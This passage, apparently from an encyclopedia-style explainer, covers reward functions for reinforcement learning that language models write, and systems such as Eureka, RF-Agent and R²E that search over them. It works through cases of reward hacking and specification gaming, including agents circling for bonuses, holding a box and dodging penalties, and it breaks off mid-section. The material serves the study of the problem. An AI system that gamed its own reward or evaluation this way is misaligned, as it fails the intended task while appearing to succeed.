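# Exploitation of model-written reward functions in policy training

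## What is a model-written reward function, and what does exploiting it mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to act by letting it try actions and giving it a number after each one. The rule that computes the number is the reward function. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote reward functions by hand. Since about 2023, researchers have also had large language models write them as code, from an English description of the task and some information about the environment. In either case, the training algorithm uses only the numbers. It adjusts the program to collect as much reward as possible, and sometimes the highest-reward behaviour it finds doesn't complete the task.

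### Policies, rewards and returns

The program being trained controls an agent, such as a robot arm or a game character, that acts in steps. At each step, the environment is in some *state* (where the arm and the object are), the agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network that takes in the state and assigns a probability to each available action. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and a *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards.

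The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. *Policy training* adjusts the network to raise the average return. Roughly, the algorithm runs many episodes, compares their returns, and makes the actions that led to higher returns more likely.

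For many tasks, the most accurate reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but it is hard to learn from. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and if it never succeeds, every episode returns zero and the algorithm cannot tell better behaviour from worse. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes tests on DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. After 3,000 episodes of training with a reward given only at the goal, policies succeeded in 99.8% of episodes on a 5×5 grid but only 2.3% on an 8×8 grid.

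The usual remedy is reward shaping, which means rewarding intermediate steps such as picking up the key or opening the door. Hand-written bonuses raised the success rate on the 8×8 grid to 100%. With bonuses that a language model wrote in a single attempt, the success rate averaged 58.3% across ten runs, with a standard deviation of 47 points. A spread that wide means most runs either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.

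People are not reliably good at shaping rewards either. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning to train an agent in a grid world called Hungry Thirsty. The agent should spend as many steps as possible fed, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Rewarding the agent only for being fed would have worked with any of the available algorithms. Even so, 97% of the experts shaped the reward, and 53% submitted a function whose best policy did the wrong thing for at least one placement of the food and water. One expert assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being fed but thirsty, and 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty. Each value looks defensible by itself, but the policy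 with the highest return under this reward function stays at the water and drinks forever.

Booth and colleagues trace such errors to how experts set rewards. 83% of the experts judged how good each state was, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over a whole trajectory. A small reward that the agent can collect at every step may therefore outweigh a large one that it can collect only once.

### The reward design problem

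If experts work by trial and error, a program can take over the trying. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, built a system that does this, in which the language model GPT-4 writes reward functions and revises the better ones. They state the task as a *reward design problem*, a definition they adapt from work by Satinder Singh and others in 2010. It has four parts:

- a world model M = (S, A, T), which consists of the possible states S, the possible actions A, and a transition function T that gives the next state;
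- a space ℛ of reward functions;
- a learning algorithm 𝒜_M, which takes a reward function R from ℛ and outputs a policy π trained to maximise it in M;
- a fitness function F, which takes a policy and outputs one number.

The goal is to find the R that maximizes F(𝒜_M(R)). In the version for language models, every part is code, an English sentence describes the task, and the answer is a program, called *reward code* from here on.

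The formula contains two nested searches. The inner loop, policy training, holds R fixed and looks for a policy with a high return. The outer loop, *reward search*, tries different reward functions and keeps those whose trained policies have high fitness. The designer can use F to score a finished policy, but the policy trains on R alone.

The formula does not require R to resemble F, and the original work gives a good reason for letting them differ. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tried 3,240 reward functions on an earlier version of Hungry Thirsty, with fitness equal to the number of steps on which the agent was fed. The best function gave a slightly lower reward for being both hungry and thirsty (−0.05) than for being only hungry (−0.01), although drinking adds nothing to fitness. Agents that learned from it ended up better fed than agents whose reward depended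 only on eating. But the useful range was narrow. Other functions made it so rewarding not to be thirsty that the agents drank far more and did not eat often enough. In a second experiment, which *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues) describes in more detail, the food was in boxes that the agent had to open. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes, but some others led agents to keep the boxes open even more of the time, at the expense of eating. So the same bonus can speed up learning or lead the agent to pursue the bonus instead of the task, depending on its size.

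How good a reward function is can also depend on the training algorithm. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty by how well agents trained on them did at the actual task. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). A reward function is therefore good or bad only for a particular 𝒜_M, and a fitness score earned under one training set-up may not carry over to another.

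### The intended task, the fitness score and the reward code

The *intended task* is what the designer wants done, whether or not any program measures it. The reward design problem contains a fitness function F, which somebody has to supply, but not the intended task itself. The benchmarks supplied F for the 29 tasks on which Ma and colleagues tested Eureka. It was a yes-or-no test of success for the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks and various formulas for the other nine. Cardenoso (2025) points out that automated reward design in general still relies on existing hand-engineered metrics like these, which is awkward for new tasks that have none.

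A policy can have a high fitness score and still leave the designer dissatisfied. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues call success rates a coarse signal because a policy may complete the nominal objective without doing what the instruction asked.

Reward code is one step further from measuring success. It usually gives a reward at every step, adding up several terms that its author, here a language model, expects to lead towards success. Ma and colleagues print an example for a robot hand that must turn an object to a goal orientation. The code rewards closeness to the goal orientation (weight 0.5) and having a fingertip near the object (0.3), and it subtracts an "angular velocity penalty" (0.2) when the object spins faster than a threshold of 0.5. The penalty is exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), which is close to 1 just above the threshold but below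 0.01 at a speed of 1.5. The code therefore penalizes spinning just above the threshold much more than fast spinning, which is presumably the reverse of what the name is meant to convey, and a reader who trusted the variable names would miss this.

The fitness score and the reward code are both *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for the intended task. A preference check is also a proxy, and it tests whether a reward function or a policy agrees with given judgements about which trajectories are better.

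### A worked example

An agent must carry a box to a target, and the designer would like this done promptly. The episode ends on delivery or after 100 steps. The fitness score is 1 if the box arrives within the episode and 0 if it does not. A language model might plausibly write this reward code:

```python
def compute_reward(touching_box, delivered):
    reward = 0.0
    if touching_box:
        reward += 0.1   # every step in contact with the box
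    if delivered:
        reward += 5.0   # once; delivery ends the episode
    return reward
```

The contact reward is ordinary shaping. An untrained agent will bump into the box long before it happens to deliver it, and the contact reward gives the algorithm a signal to learn from until then. The reward for delivery is fifty times the reward for a step of contact, so the priorities look right at first glance.

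Suppose the agent reaches the box at step 6. If it carries the box straight to the target and delivers at step 20, it has 15 steps of contact and a return of 15 × 0.1 + 5 = 6.5. If it grips the box and stays put until time runs out, it has 95 steps of contact and a return of 95 × 0.1 = 9.5.

| Behaviour | Steps in contact | Fitness score | Return (undiscounted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never finds the box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
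| Delivers at step 20 | 15 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Holds the box, never delivers | 95 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Holds the box, delivers at step 100 | 95 | 1 | 14.5 |

Delivery ends the episode, which stops the small rewards. Any delivery before step 50 yields less total reward than never delivering. Raising the delivery reward from 5 to 9 would make prompt delivery yield more than holding (10.5 versus 9.5), but the agent would still have a reason to delay.

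The behaviour in the last row of the table receives the most reward, but it takes exact timing, which is hard for a policy that cannot observe the step count. It also shows that a policy can get a perfect fitness score without doing the task as intended, because it sits on the box for 80 steps and delivers it at the final moment, when the designer wanted it promptly.

Whether a policy can exploit this five-line reward function by holding still instead of delivering depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the value Wang and colleagues used, holding still yields a discounted return of 5.85, compared with 5.46 for delivery at step 20. With γ = 0.95, also a common setting, delivery yields 2.72 and holding still only 1.54, because most of the contact rewards come too late to count for much.

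### Exploiting a reward and failing to learn it

*Proxy exploitation* means raising the score on a proxy through behaviour that fails or harms the intended task. Holding the box exploits one proxy, the reward code. Delivering at step 100 exploits both the reward code and the fitness score.

Exploiting a reward function is more commonly called reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe it as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. They note that both rewards often rise together early in training, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines it similarly for language models, as behaviour that maximises the proxy while degrading or bypassing the objective. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna,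 Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They attribute the problem to the specification rather than to a fault in the learning algorithm.

Two examples predate model-written rewards but show the same mechanism. In a block-stacking task, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. If a reward search had also used that height as its fitness score, it would have recorded a success. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* reports that the researchers assumed this score would reflect finishing the race, but the trained boat circled and hit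 the same targets repeatedly.

A policy can exploit a reward function without finding the behaviour that earns the most reward. Skalse and colleagues make the same observation about the known cases. Holding the box, for example, is exploitation even though it earns 9.5 when 14.5 is available.

A policy can also fail at the task because it has learned nothing. The agent that never finds the box has a fitness score of 0, as does the agent that holds it for 95 steps, but their returns differ. The first agent may need more training or larger bonuses, but either could make the second agent's behavior worse.

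After a short trial run, Wang and colleagues flag possible exploitation if the mean reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. If the mean reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, they consider the shaping too weak to guide the agent. They saw high reward with low success on the 8×8 DoorKey grid, where one model-written function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a large return but reaching the goal only about 5% of the time.

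They call the rule a heuristic and not a proof of reward hacking, and their own results support this. On another grid task, KeyCorridor, success rose from 71% to 100% when they switched off the exploitation warning, which suggests that false alarms had been prompting the language model to rewrite functions that were working. (The comparison rests on three runs per condition, so the size of the gap means little.) The box example shows the likely confusion. Early in training, a policy that has learned to grip the box but not yet to carry it also shows a high return and no deliveries. A better reward function would lead it to go on to deliver, but this one gives it little reason to, because most of its first deliveries will earn less reward than holding on would have. To tell the two cases apart, one has to compare the reward the code gives for doing the task with the reward it gives for the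 behaviour the policy has settled into, and the summary statistics don't include that comparison.

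## How do systems write, choose and revise reward code?

A reward search can fix a bad reward function only if the language model receives some information about the trained policy. That information might be a single score, a record of how each reward term changed during training, or comments from a person or another model that watched a video of the policy. Systems also differ in how they choose which reward function to keep. Most recent ones borrow their basic loop from Eureka.

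### Eureka

Eureka's prompt contains an English task description and the environment's source code, minus any existing reward code. Ma and colleagues use a script to extract only the parts of the code that define the state and action variables. This keeps the prompt short and avoids exposing the simulator's internals. Otherwise, GPT-4 gets only generic advice on reward design and formatting, including an instruction to return each reward component's value as well as the total.

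The search then repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently from the same prompt. Some don't run, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 did.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each function that runs, and the fitness function F scores the policy.
3. The system picks the reward function with the highest score and adds its code to the prompt, along with a text summary of how training went. Ma and colleagues call this summary *reward reflection*.
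4. GPT-4 writes 16 new versions of that function.

After five iterations, the system returns the highest-scoring function from any iteration. Ma and colleagues ran this search five times per environment, so one task could require up to 400 rounds of policy training. This is only practical because their simulator runs very fast on graphics processors.

Reward reflection gives GPT-4 a summary of training, because F measures how well a policy did but not why. The summary lists the values of each reward component and of F at several points during training. If a component barely changes, for example, the policy is probably not learning from it, and GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. The summary also reflects the training algorithm in use, so GPT-4 can fit its revisions to that algorithm.

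GPT-4 can change a constant, rewrite a term or add a new one, and the robot-hand code from the previous section contains all three kinds of change. One revision raised a constant in the rotation term from 20 to 30. Another replaced the distance term. As printed, the original term added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand received more reward for moving away. The new term shrinks as the distance grows. A third revision added the misdesigned "angular velocity penalty". Reward reflection is a weak safeguard against such mistakes because it contains numbers but no description of what the hand is doing. The Reward Design Agent of Lee and colleagues adds such a description by having a vision-language model evaluate the trajectories.

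Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with reward functions that the benchmarks' designers had written by hand for the 29 tasks, which involve ten kinds of robot. They report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The 83% figure seems to include ties, because it matches the 24 tasks on which they report that Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards (all nine IsaacGym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks). However, the designers had tuned the training settings for the human rewards, which should have put Eureka at a disadvantage.

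When GPT-4 received only the values of F, without reward reflection, the average normalized score on the IsaacGym tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger drops for more complex robots. Iteration also helped, as two rounds of 16 functions did better than 32 functions written at once.

Most of Eureka's reward functions correlated weakly with the human-written ones, and a few that correlated negatively still performed much better than the human-written ones. This suggests that Eureka's search finds solutions experts would not have tried. It also means that a reviewer can't judge reward code by how closely it resembles an expert's.

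All of these results are measured by F, which was also used to select the reward functions, so they show that the search is good at raising F. Ma and colleagues also tried a variant in which a person wrote the feedback after watching a simulated humanoid run. When they showed 20 people videos of this policy and one from the standard search, a large majority preferred the policy from human feedback. It ran a bit slower, so a search that ranked policies by speed alone would have rejected it.

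### Templates and free-form code

A few months before Eureka, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the language model much less freedom. GPT-4 first fills in a template that describes the robot's motion in English. A second prompt has it translate the description into settings for predefined reward terms. The reward always has the form

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

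Here rᵢ measures how far a quantity is from its target ψᵢ, nᵢ converts that difference into a non-negative penalty, and wᵢ is a weight. For body height h, for instance, r = h − ψ. GPT-4 selects the terms and sets their weights and targets, but it can't create new terms.

Language to Rewards uses a planner, MuJoCo MPC, instead of training a policy. The planner computes a short sequence of actions with a high total reward and recomputes it as the robot moves. The user can see the result right away and correct it. In one demonstration, four successive instructions got a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk. The system could solve 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline that combined ready-made skills. The template also helped GPT-4 cover intermediate steps. Without it, GPT-4 often rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle.

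Yu and colleagues note that the restrictions make the system more stable but less flexible. Someone has to write a template for each type of robot, and the version they tested can't express rewards that change over time. When Ma and colleagues tried the approach on Eureka's tasks, they built the predefined terms from parts of the human reward functions where they could. The approach did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on complex ones.

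In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 writes the whole reward function without a template, as in Eureka, but from a compact description of the environment instead of the source code. The description is a set of Python classes that list the robot, the objects and their properties. The prompt also lists useful library functions and can include an example, which the system retrieves from a collection of verified reward functions by finding the most similar instruction. If the code fails to run, the system sends the error message back to GPT-4.

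Text2Reward then trains a policy on this one function, without a batch of candidates or a fitness score to choose between them. A person can watch a video of the policy and comment on it without seeing the code. For example, "lie down" was ambiguous for a four-legged robot because it didn't specify which way up the body should be. A user clarified this, and GPT-4 rewrote the reward function. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the prompt had included an example. Feedback helped less when the first reward function was poor.

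Policies trained on Text2Reward's code did about as well as or better than those trained on expert rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. The system also taught simulated robots six new movements, such as a backflip, with success rates of 94% to 100%. These movements had no fitness function, so Xie and colleagues judged success by watching 100 rollouts of each. That is manageable for six policies but would be a lot of work for the hundreds that Eureka trains on a single task, which is a practical reason to keep an automated score.

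### Better search with the same score

Eureka starts each iteration from the best reward function of the previous iteration, even if all 16 functions generated in that iteration were worse than their predecessor. Three systems from 2026 try to make better use of earlier attempts but still select reward functions by fitness.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, store every reward function in a tree, in which each function's children are revisions of it. To decide what to revise next, the system uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that balances promising options against ones it has rarely tried. At each branch, it moves to the child with the highest value of

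(Q − Q_min)/(Q_max − Q_min) + λ · (√(2 log(N_parent + 1)/N_child) + σ(v))

Q starts at the function's fitness and moves towards the best value among its children, so a mediocre function can rank highly if its revisions do well. N counts visits, so the square root is larger for options the search has visited less often. The last term, v, is the language model's estimate of how likely the reward function is to produce an expert-level policy, and σ rescales it. Gao and colleagues include this estimate because early reward functions for hard tasks often all have a fitness near zero, so the search can't rank them by fitness alone. The weight λ shrinks over time, so measured fitness matters more towards the end.

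After the search picks a function, the language model revises it in one of five ways. It can change the terms, adjust the weights, borrow terms from high-scoring functions, reason about the sequence of revisions so far, or write a function with a different structure.

Gao and colleagues tested RF-Agent on 17 tasks. For the seven in IsaacGym, they scaled scores so that training directly on the fitness score gives 0 and training on the human-written reward gives 1. With GPT-4o-mini and the same budget of 80 reward functions, RF-Agent averaged 1.70 and Eureka 0.63. With the larger GPT-4o, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 and Eureka 2.00. Starting from Eureka with GPT-4o-mini, upgrading to GPT-4o raised the average more (by 1.37) than switching to RF-Agent did (by 1.07).

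*R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of the five reward functions with the highest fitness so far and prompts the language model in three roles. The *Explorer* receives the best function and a random one from the pool, with instructions to try something different. The *Guardian* receives only the best function and makes cautious changes, such as rescaling a term. The *Evolver* combines the best function with another from the pool. A new function replaces the worst one in the pool if its policy scores higher.

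Like Eureka, R²E runs for five iterations of 16 candidates. The first iteration has no roles. After that, the split shifts from 12 Explorer, 2 Guardian and 2 Evolver candidates to no Explorer candidates and 8 each for Guardian and Evolver, so the search starts broad and ends with refinements. On a task where a robot hand turns an object, Explorer functions had an average fitness of 4.9, compared with 17.7 for Evolver functions and 18.8 for Guardian functions. The Explorer's results varied the most, as expected from its instructions.

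The schedule and the size of the pool both affect performance. The success rate on a two-handed pen task was 73% with a nearly even split throughout and 90% with the changing split. Enlarging the pool from five functions to 16 cut the score on Ant, where a four-legged robot has to run fast, from 7.26 to 3.84. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop to weaker functions staying in the pool and serving as the basis for new ones.

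R²E was tested on 14 tasks. It had the highest average success rate on each of the eight two-handed manipulation tasks. On the other six, it was compared with Eureka, RF-Agent and REvolve, an evolutionary method run here with automated feedback instead of human feedback. All four methods used the language model Qwen3-Max. On the scale, 0 is again the result of training on the fitness score and 1 is the result of training on the human reward. The right-hand column gives the average without FrankaCabinet, a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet, recalculated from the per-task scores.

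| Method | Reported average, six tasks | Average without FrankaCabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

FrankaCabinet has a large effect because the human reward does so badly on it. Its score is 0.123, so R²E's score of 1.0 counts as 8.1 on the normalized scale. Without this task, the ranking is the same, but R²E's lead over Eureka shrinks from about 70% to about 20%. The same task also accounts for more than half of RF-Agent's 2.68 in the earlier comparison. (The reported REvolve average may contain an error, since its six per-task scores average 1.97.)

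A larger search helped R²E further. Running seven iterations instead of five raised the Ant score from 7.26 to 7.68, and using 24 candidates per iteration instead of 16 raised it to 7.98.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches over individual reward terms instead of whole functions. The system keeps a pool of named terms, and the language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite them. Each reward function is a weighted sum of terms from the pool. If every new version falls too far below the best fitness so far, the system goes back to the previous pool. Liu and colleagues report improvements of 25.2% on locomotion tasks and 6.6% on manipulation tasks over strong baselines.

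MLREF weights each reward term partly by the language model's judgement and partly by how closely the term's reward tracks fitness during training. The second measure could be misleading. In the box-carrying example, an agent would probably both touch the box and deliver it more often as it starts to learn. The contact reward would look useful, even though it later gives the agent a reason not to deliver.

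### Changing what selects the reward

Other systems work without a ready-made fitness score. *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an early one for the game Minecraft, has GPT-4 write a reward function, review the code before training, and then analyse the final moments of failed trajectories to suggest improvements. Each revision replaces the last, and the system does not choose between competing candidates.

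In one example, an agent searched for diamonds underground. At first it exploited a reward for movement by moving back and forth, so GPT-4 changed the code to reward visiting new places. The agent also kept dying in lava, so the next revision penalized having lava in view. The agent exploited this penalty by looking up or down, which kept lava out of view but stopped it from exploring. A third revision restricted the camera angle, and the agent learned to turn away from lava and continue.

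Li and colleagues also fix the size of the rewards. Reaching the goal is worth 1, intermediate progress is worth 0.1 per step, and GPT-4 only chooses whether each part is positive, negative or zero. This prevents mismatched reward sizes, but it doesn't limit the total reward. Ignoring discounting, ten steps of progress are worth as much as reaching the goal, and a diamond search can last 60,000 steps.

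When a task has no obvious formula for success, another option is to let a model compare the trained policies. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the Eureka team) aims for a racing agent that wins while following the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four iterations, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions, and a preference check against earlier trajectories eliminates five. According to the paper, too few preferences had been collected for this check to help much. A policy is trained on each remaining reward function, and the vision-language model GPT-4.1 compares every pair of policies using video and driving data. A statistical model turns the comparisons into a ranking, and a person comments on the winner.

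GPT-4.1 agreed with human judges 74% of the time, nearly as often as the judges agreed with each other (79%). With video alone, it agreed with them 63% of the time. In ten repetitions of the search, all ten final agents stayed within limits on collisions and time off the track. Three of them also finished ahead of GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent, on average. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of the ten agents stayed within the limits. GPT-4.1 still chose the winners in that version, so judging policies well was not enough to keep most agents within the limits.

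A language model can also write the fitness score. The system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) generates evaluation metrics from the task description, and a "council" of programs uses them to choose a reward function after training, so the system doesn't need a benchmark's score. But the reward code and the metrics come from the same description, so a single misreading could affect both.

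*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) focuses on styles of movement, such as a robot dog's trot, that are easier to recognize than to define. Like RF-Agent, ROOT keeps a tree of past attempts, but it also stores descriptions of what each policy did, which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes from videos. The language model uses this history to decide which earlier reward function to return to and what to change. At the end, ROOT picks the policy whose description best matches the request.

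A panel of three other vision-language models gave ROOT's policies an average rating of 4.14 out of 5 across seven tasks, compared with 3.56 for the strongest baseline. Human evaluators preferred ROOT's policies to the baselines' in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task. In tests on three of the tasks, removing the history reduced average gait accuracy from 51% to 11%, and removing the video descriptions as well reduced it to 2%. Sadikoglu and colleagues did not test the history without the video descriptions, so the descriptions' separate effect is unclear. The error bars cover repeated rollouts of one selected policy, so they leave out the variation between searches, which can be substantial.

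Vision-language models can misjudge movement, too. On the trotting task, the panel gave 3.94 out of 5 to a baseline whose measured accuracy was zero. ROOT uses a different model to analyze its videos, but that model could make similar mistakes.

Some systems, such as CARD, also screen reward code before training any policy, which saves a lot of computing time. In an example from *ENPIRE* (2026), a coding agent writes a program that uses camera images to detect whether a zip tie is fastened. The program's accuracy is measured on labelled images of successes and failures. The agent may study the program's errors, but it can't train on these images or change how the accuracy is calculated. The final program checks two camera views, because an unfastened tie can look fastened from a single view. However, the labelled images come from a recording session, and a policy trained to trigger the detector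 may find situations that nobody recorded.

Some newer systems give the language model no more freedom than earlier ones did. The review *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes ReCoVLA, in which a vision-language model labels a robot's failure and a fixed program matches the label to predefined reward terms, much as in Language to Rewards. It also covers CRWM, which generates reward code in a single pass using causal information from earlier experiments on rewards.

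The table below compares the main systems. "Fitness score" means a score that someone supplied in advance.

| System | Input to the language model | What selects the reward | Policy trained before selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards, Yu and colleagues | Instruction, motion template, list of reward terms | No automatic selection; the user watches and corrects | No, a planner chooses the actions |
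| Text2Reward, Xie and colleagues | Instruction, Python description of the environment, sometimes one example | No automatic selection; a person can request changes | Yes, before the person comments |
| Eureka, Ma and colleagues | Task, environment source code, training record of the best function | Fitness score | Yes |
| Auto MC-Reward, Li and colleagues | Task, game information, analysis of failures | Code review; each revision replaces the last | No, but training precedes each revision |
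| Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues | Task, list of state and action variables, human comments | Preference check, then a vision-language model's comparisons | Only for the second stage |
| *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* | Task and system description | Metrics written by a language model | Yes |
| RF-Agent, Gao and colleagues | Task, observation code, tree of earlier functions | Fitness score; the model's own estimate also guides the search | Yes |
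| R²E, Chang and colleagues | Task, environment code, functions from a pool of five | Fitness score | Yes |
| MLREF, Liu and colleagues | Task, environment code, pool of reward terms, training feedback | Fitness score | Yes |
| ROOT, Sadikoglu and colleagues | Task, environment description, history with video descriptions | Match between the request and the recorded descriptions | Yes |
| Zip-tie detector, *ENPIRE* | Detection task, errors on labelled images | Accuracy on labelled images | No |

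## In what ways does reward code go wrong in training?

Reward code can run without errors and still produce a policy that fails at the task. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write complete training set-ups, including the reward code, from English task descriptions. The set-ups that Claude Code wrote ran in nine of ten trials on each of three simulated tasks (walking on four legs, walking on two, and lifting an object), but none of the 30 trials produced a policy that met the success criterion.

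Some failed policies exploit their reward code, while others have learned too little. The documented mistakes in reward code fall roughly into five kinds, some of which can lead to either outcome.

### A bonus the policy can collect repeatedly

The DoorKey function whose agent learned to walk in circles contained a rule that amounts to this:

```python
if action == 2:              # 2 means "move forward"
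    shaped_reward += 0.02
```

Even a small bonus of 0.02 per forward step adds up to 0.5 after 25 steps. Wang and colleagues call this pattern *reward flooding*. The policy clearly exploits the bonus, and its success rate is only about 5%.

Another function for the same grid gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Holding the key for 25 steps therefore earned as much as opening the door. The usual fix is a flag that the code carries from one step to the next:

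```python
if carrying_key and not state["key_picked_up"]:
    shaped_reward += 0.2
    state["key_picked_up"] = True
```

The agent can collect this bonus only once per episode. Wang and colleagues point out that even a one-time bonus can change which trajectory earns the most reward, unless it is a form of potential-based shaping.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a very small repeatable reward can dominate an agent's behavior. In their three-state example, the agent starts in a waiting state that takes many steps to leave. It then passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward M, and returns to the waiting state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

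If M = 20 and the average wait is 100 steps, a full cycle lasts 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. A designer might give the intermediate state a reward of 1, a twentieth of the goal's, because the agent has to pass through it. Completing cycles then earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. A policy that maximises this new reward never reaches the goal, and under the original reward it averages −1 per step, the worst possible result. With a bonus of M/20, staying in the intermediate state earns more per step than completing cycles whenever the average wait exceeds 19 steps, however large M is.

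Marklund and colleagues trace the problem to environments where the agent can't return to the goal often but can easily stay in or return to a state that leads there. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, but DoorKey has similar features because reaching the goal ends the episode, while the agent can hold the key until time runs out.

### A reward for keeping the episode going

Reward code for walking robots often includes a survival bonus:

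```python
if not fallen:
    reward += 5.0            # every step; a fall ends the episode
```

A positive reward at every step is also a repeatable bonus, but the agent can collect it just by keeping the episode from ending. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate behaviour, demonstrates the effect in an environment with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. Although the reward contains no information about any task, the best policy is to stay as long as possible if every reward is +1 and to leave at once if every reward is −1.

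The size of the bonus matters too. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compares survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker with hand-written rewards. A bonus of 1 worked best. With 5, the policy exploited the bonus by standing still. With 0, training got stuck on falling forward, which is closer to plain failure than to exploitation, since the policy never found a basic walking gait.

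The same thing can happen when the reward is learned from demonstrations instead of computed by fixed code. In every environment tested in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents given only positive rewards failed to learn the task, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. In GoToDoor, a task with several ways to end an episode, agents given only negative rewards finished sooner than agents given mixed rewards but succeeded less often, because they sometimes ended the episode without doing the task. A penalty for every step, which a language model might add to encourage speed, creates the same incentive if the agent has a quick way to end the episode.

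### A variable or action number with the wrong meaning

In MiniGrid, the collection of grid worlds that includes DoorKey, action 0 turns the agent left, 1 turns it right and 2 moves it forward. Wang and colleagues found that the language model sometimes got these numbers wrong, and they added a warning to the prompt that the numbers are not directions. A line like the following would be a natural result of the mistake:

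```python
if action == 0:              # meant as "move up"; really "turn left"
    shaped_reward += 0.02
```

An agent could exploit this by spinning on the spot. But a misread name can also leave the agent with no reward to exploit. The model sometimes used information fields that the environment doesn't provide, and Python code can easily hide that error:

```python
if info.get("door_open", False):   # no such field, so always False
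    shaped_reward += 0.25
```

If reward code looks up a missing key such as `"door_open"` in a way that returns a default value, the code runs but the agent never gets the bonus. Written as `info["door_open"]`, the same mistake would stop the program and somebody would notice. Such visible errors are common but mostly just waste time. *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025) describes a test with 600 reward functions for coordinating groups of vehicles, and sorts the errors into semantic errors (mostly undefined or nonexistent variables), syntax errors and runtime errors. When the language model analysed the environment's code before writing the reward functions, semantic and runtime errors fell substantially. A few syntax errors remained, mainly missing closing brackets.

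A variable can also exist and have the right name but measure something slightly different. Je-Gal and colleagues found an example in code that OpenAI's Codex wrote for Ant, the four-legged robot. In simplified form, it was

```python
forward_reward = max(v_x, 0.0)
```

The reward should depend on speed in a fixed direction across the floor, but the agent's observations gave speed relative to the robot's body, and the design didn't specify a conversion. If the code uses the body-relative speed, an ant robot that turns around and runs away from the target still gets the full forward reward. The code raises no error, because both speeds are numbers in metres per second.

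Whether misreading a variable leads to exploitation depends on what the variable actually measures. The policy will probably exploit a variable it can easily increase, such as one that measures turning left or running in any direction. If the variable never changes, the policy just gets less help from the reward.

Wang and colleagues also found that documenting every action number and field in the prompt largely prevents these mistakes. After they did this, none of the functions they trained on used an undocumented field or an invalid action number, although that check can't detect a valid action number used in the wrong place.

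### A requirement missing from the code

Suppose a robot has to scratch an itch on a patient's arm, and the reward depends only on distance:

```python
reward = -distance(tool, itch)
```

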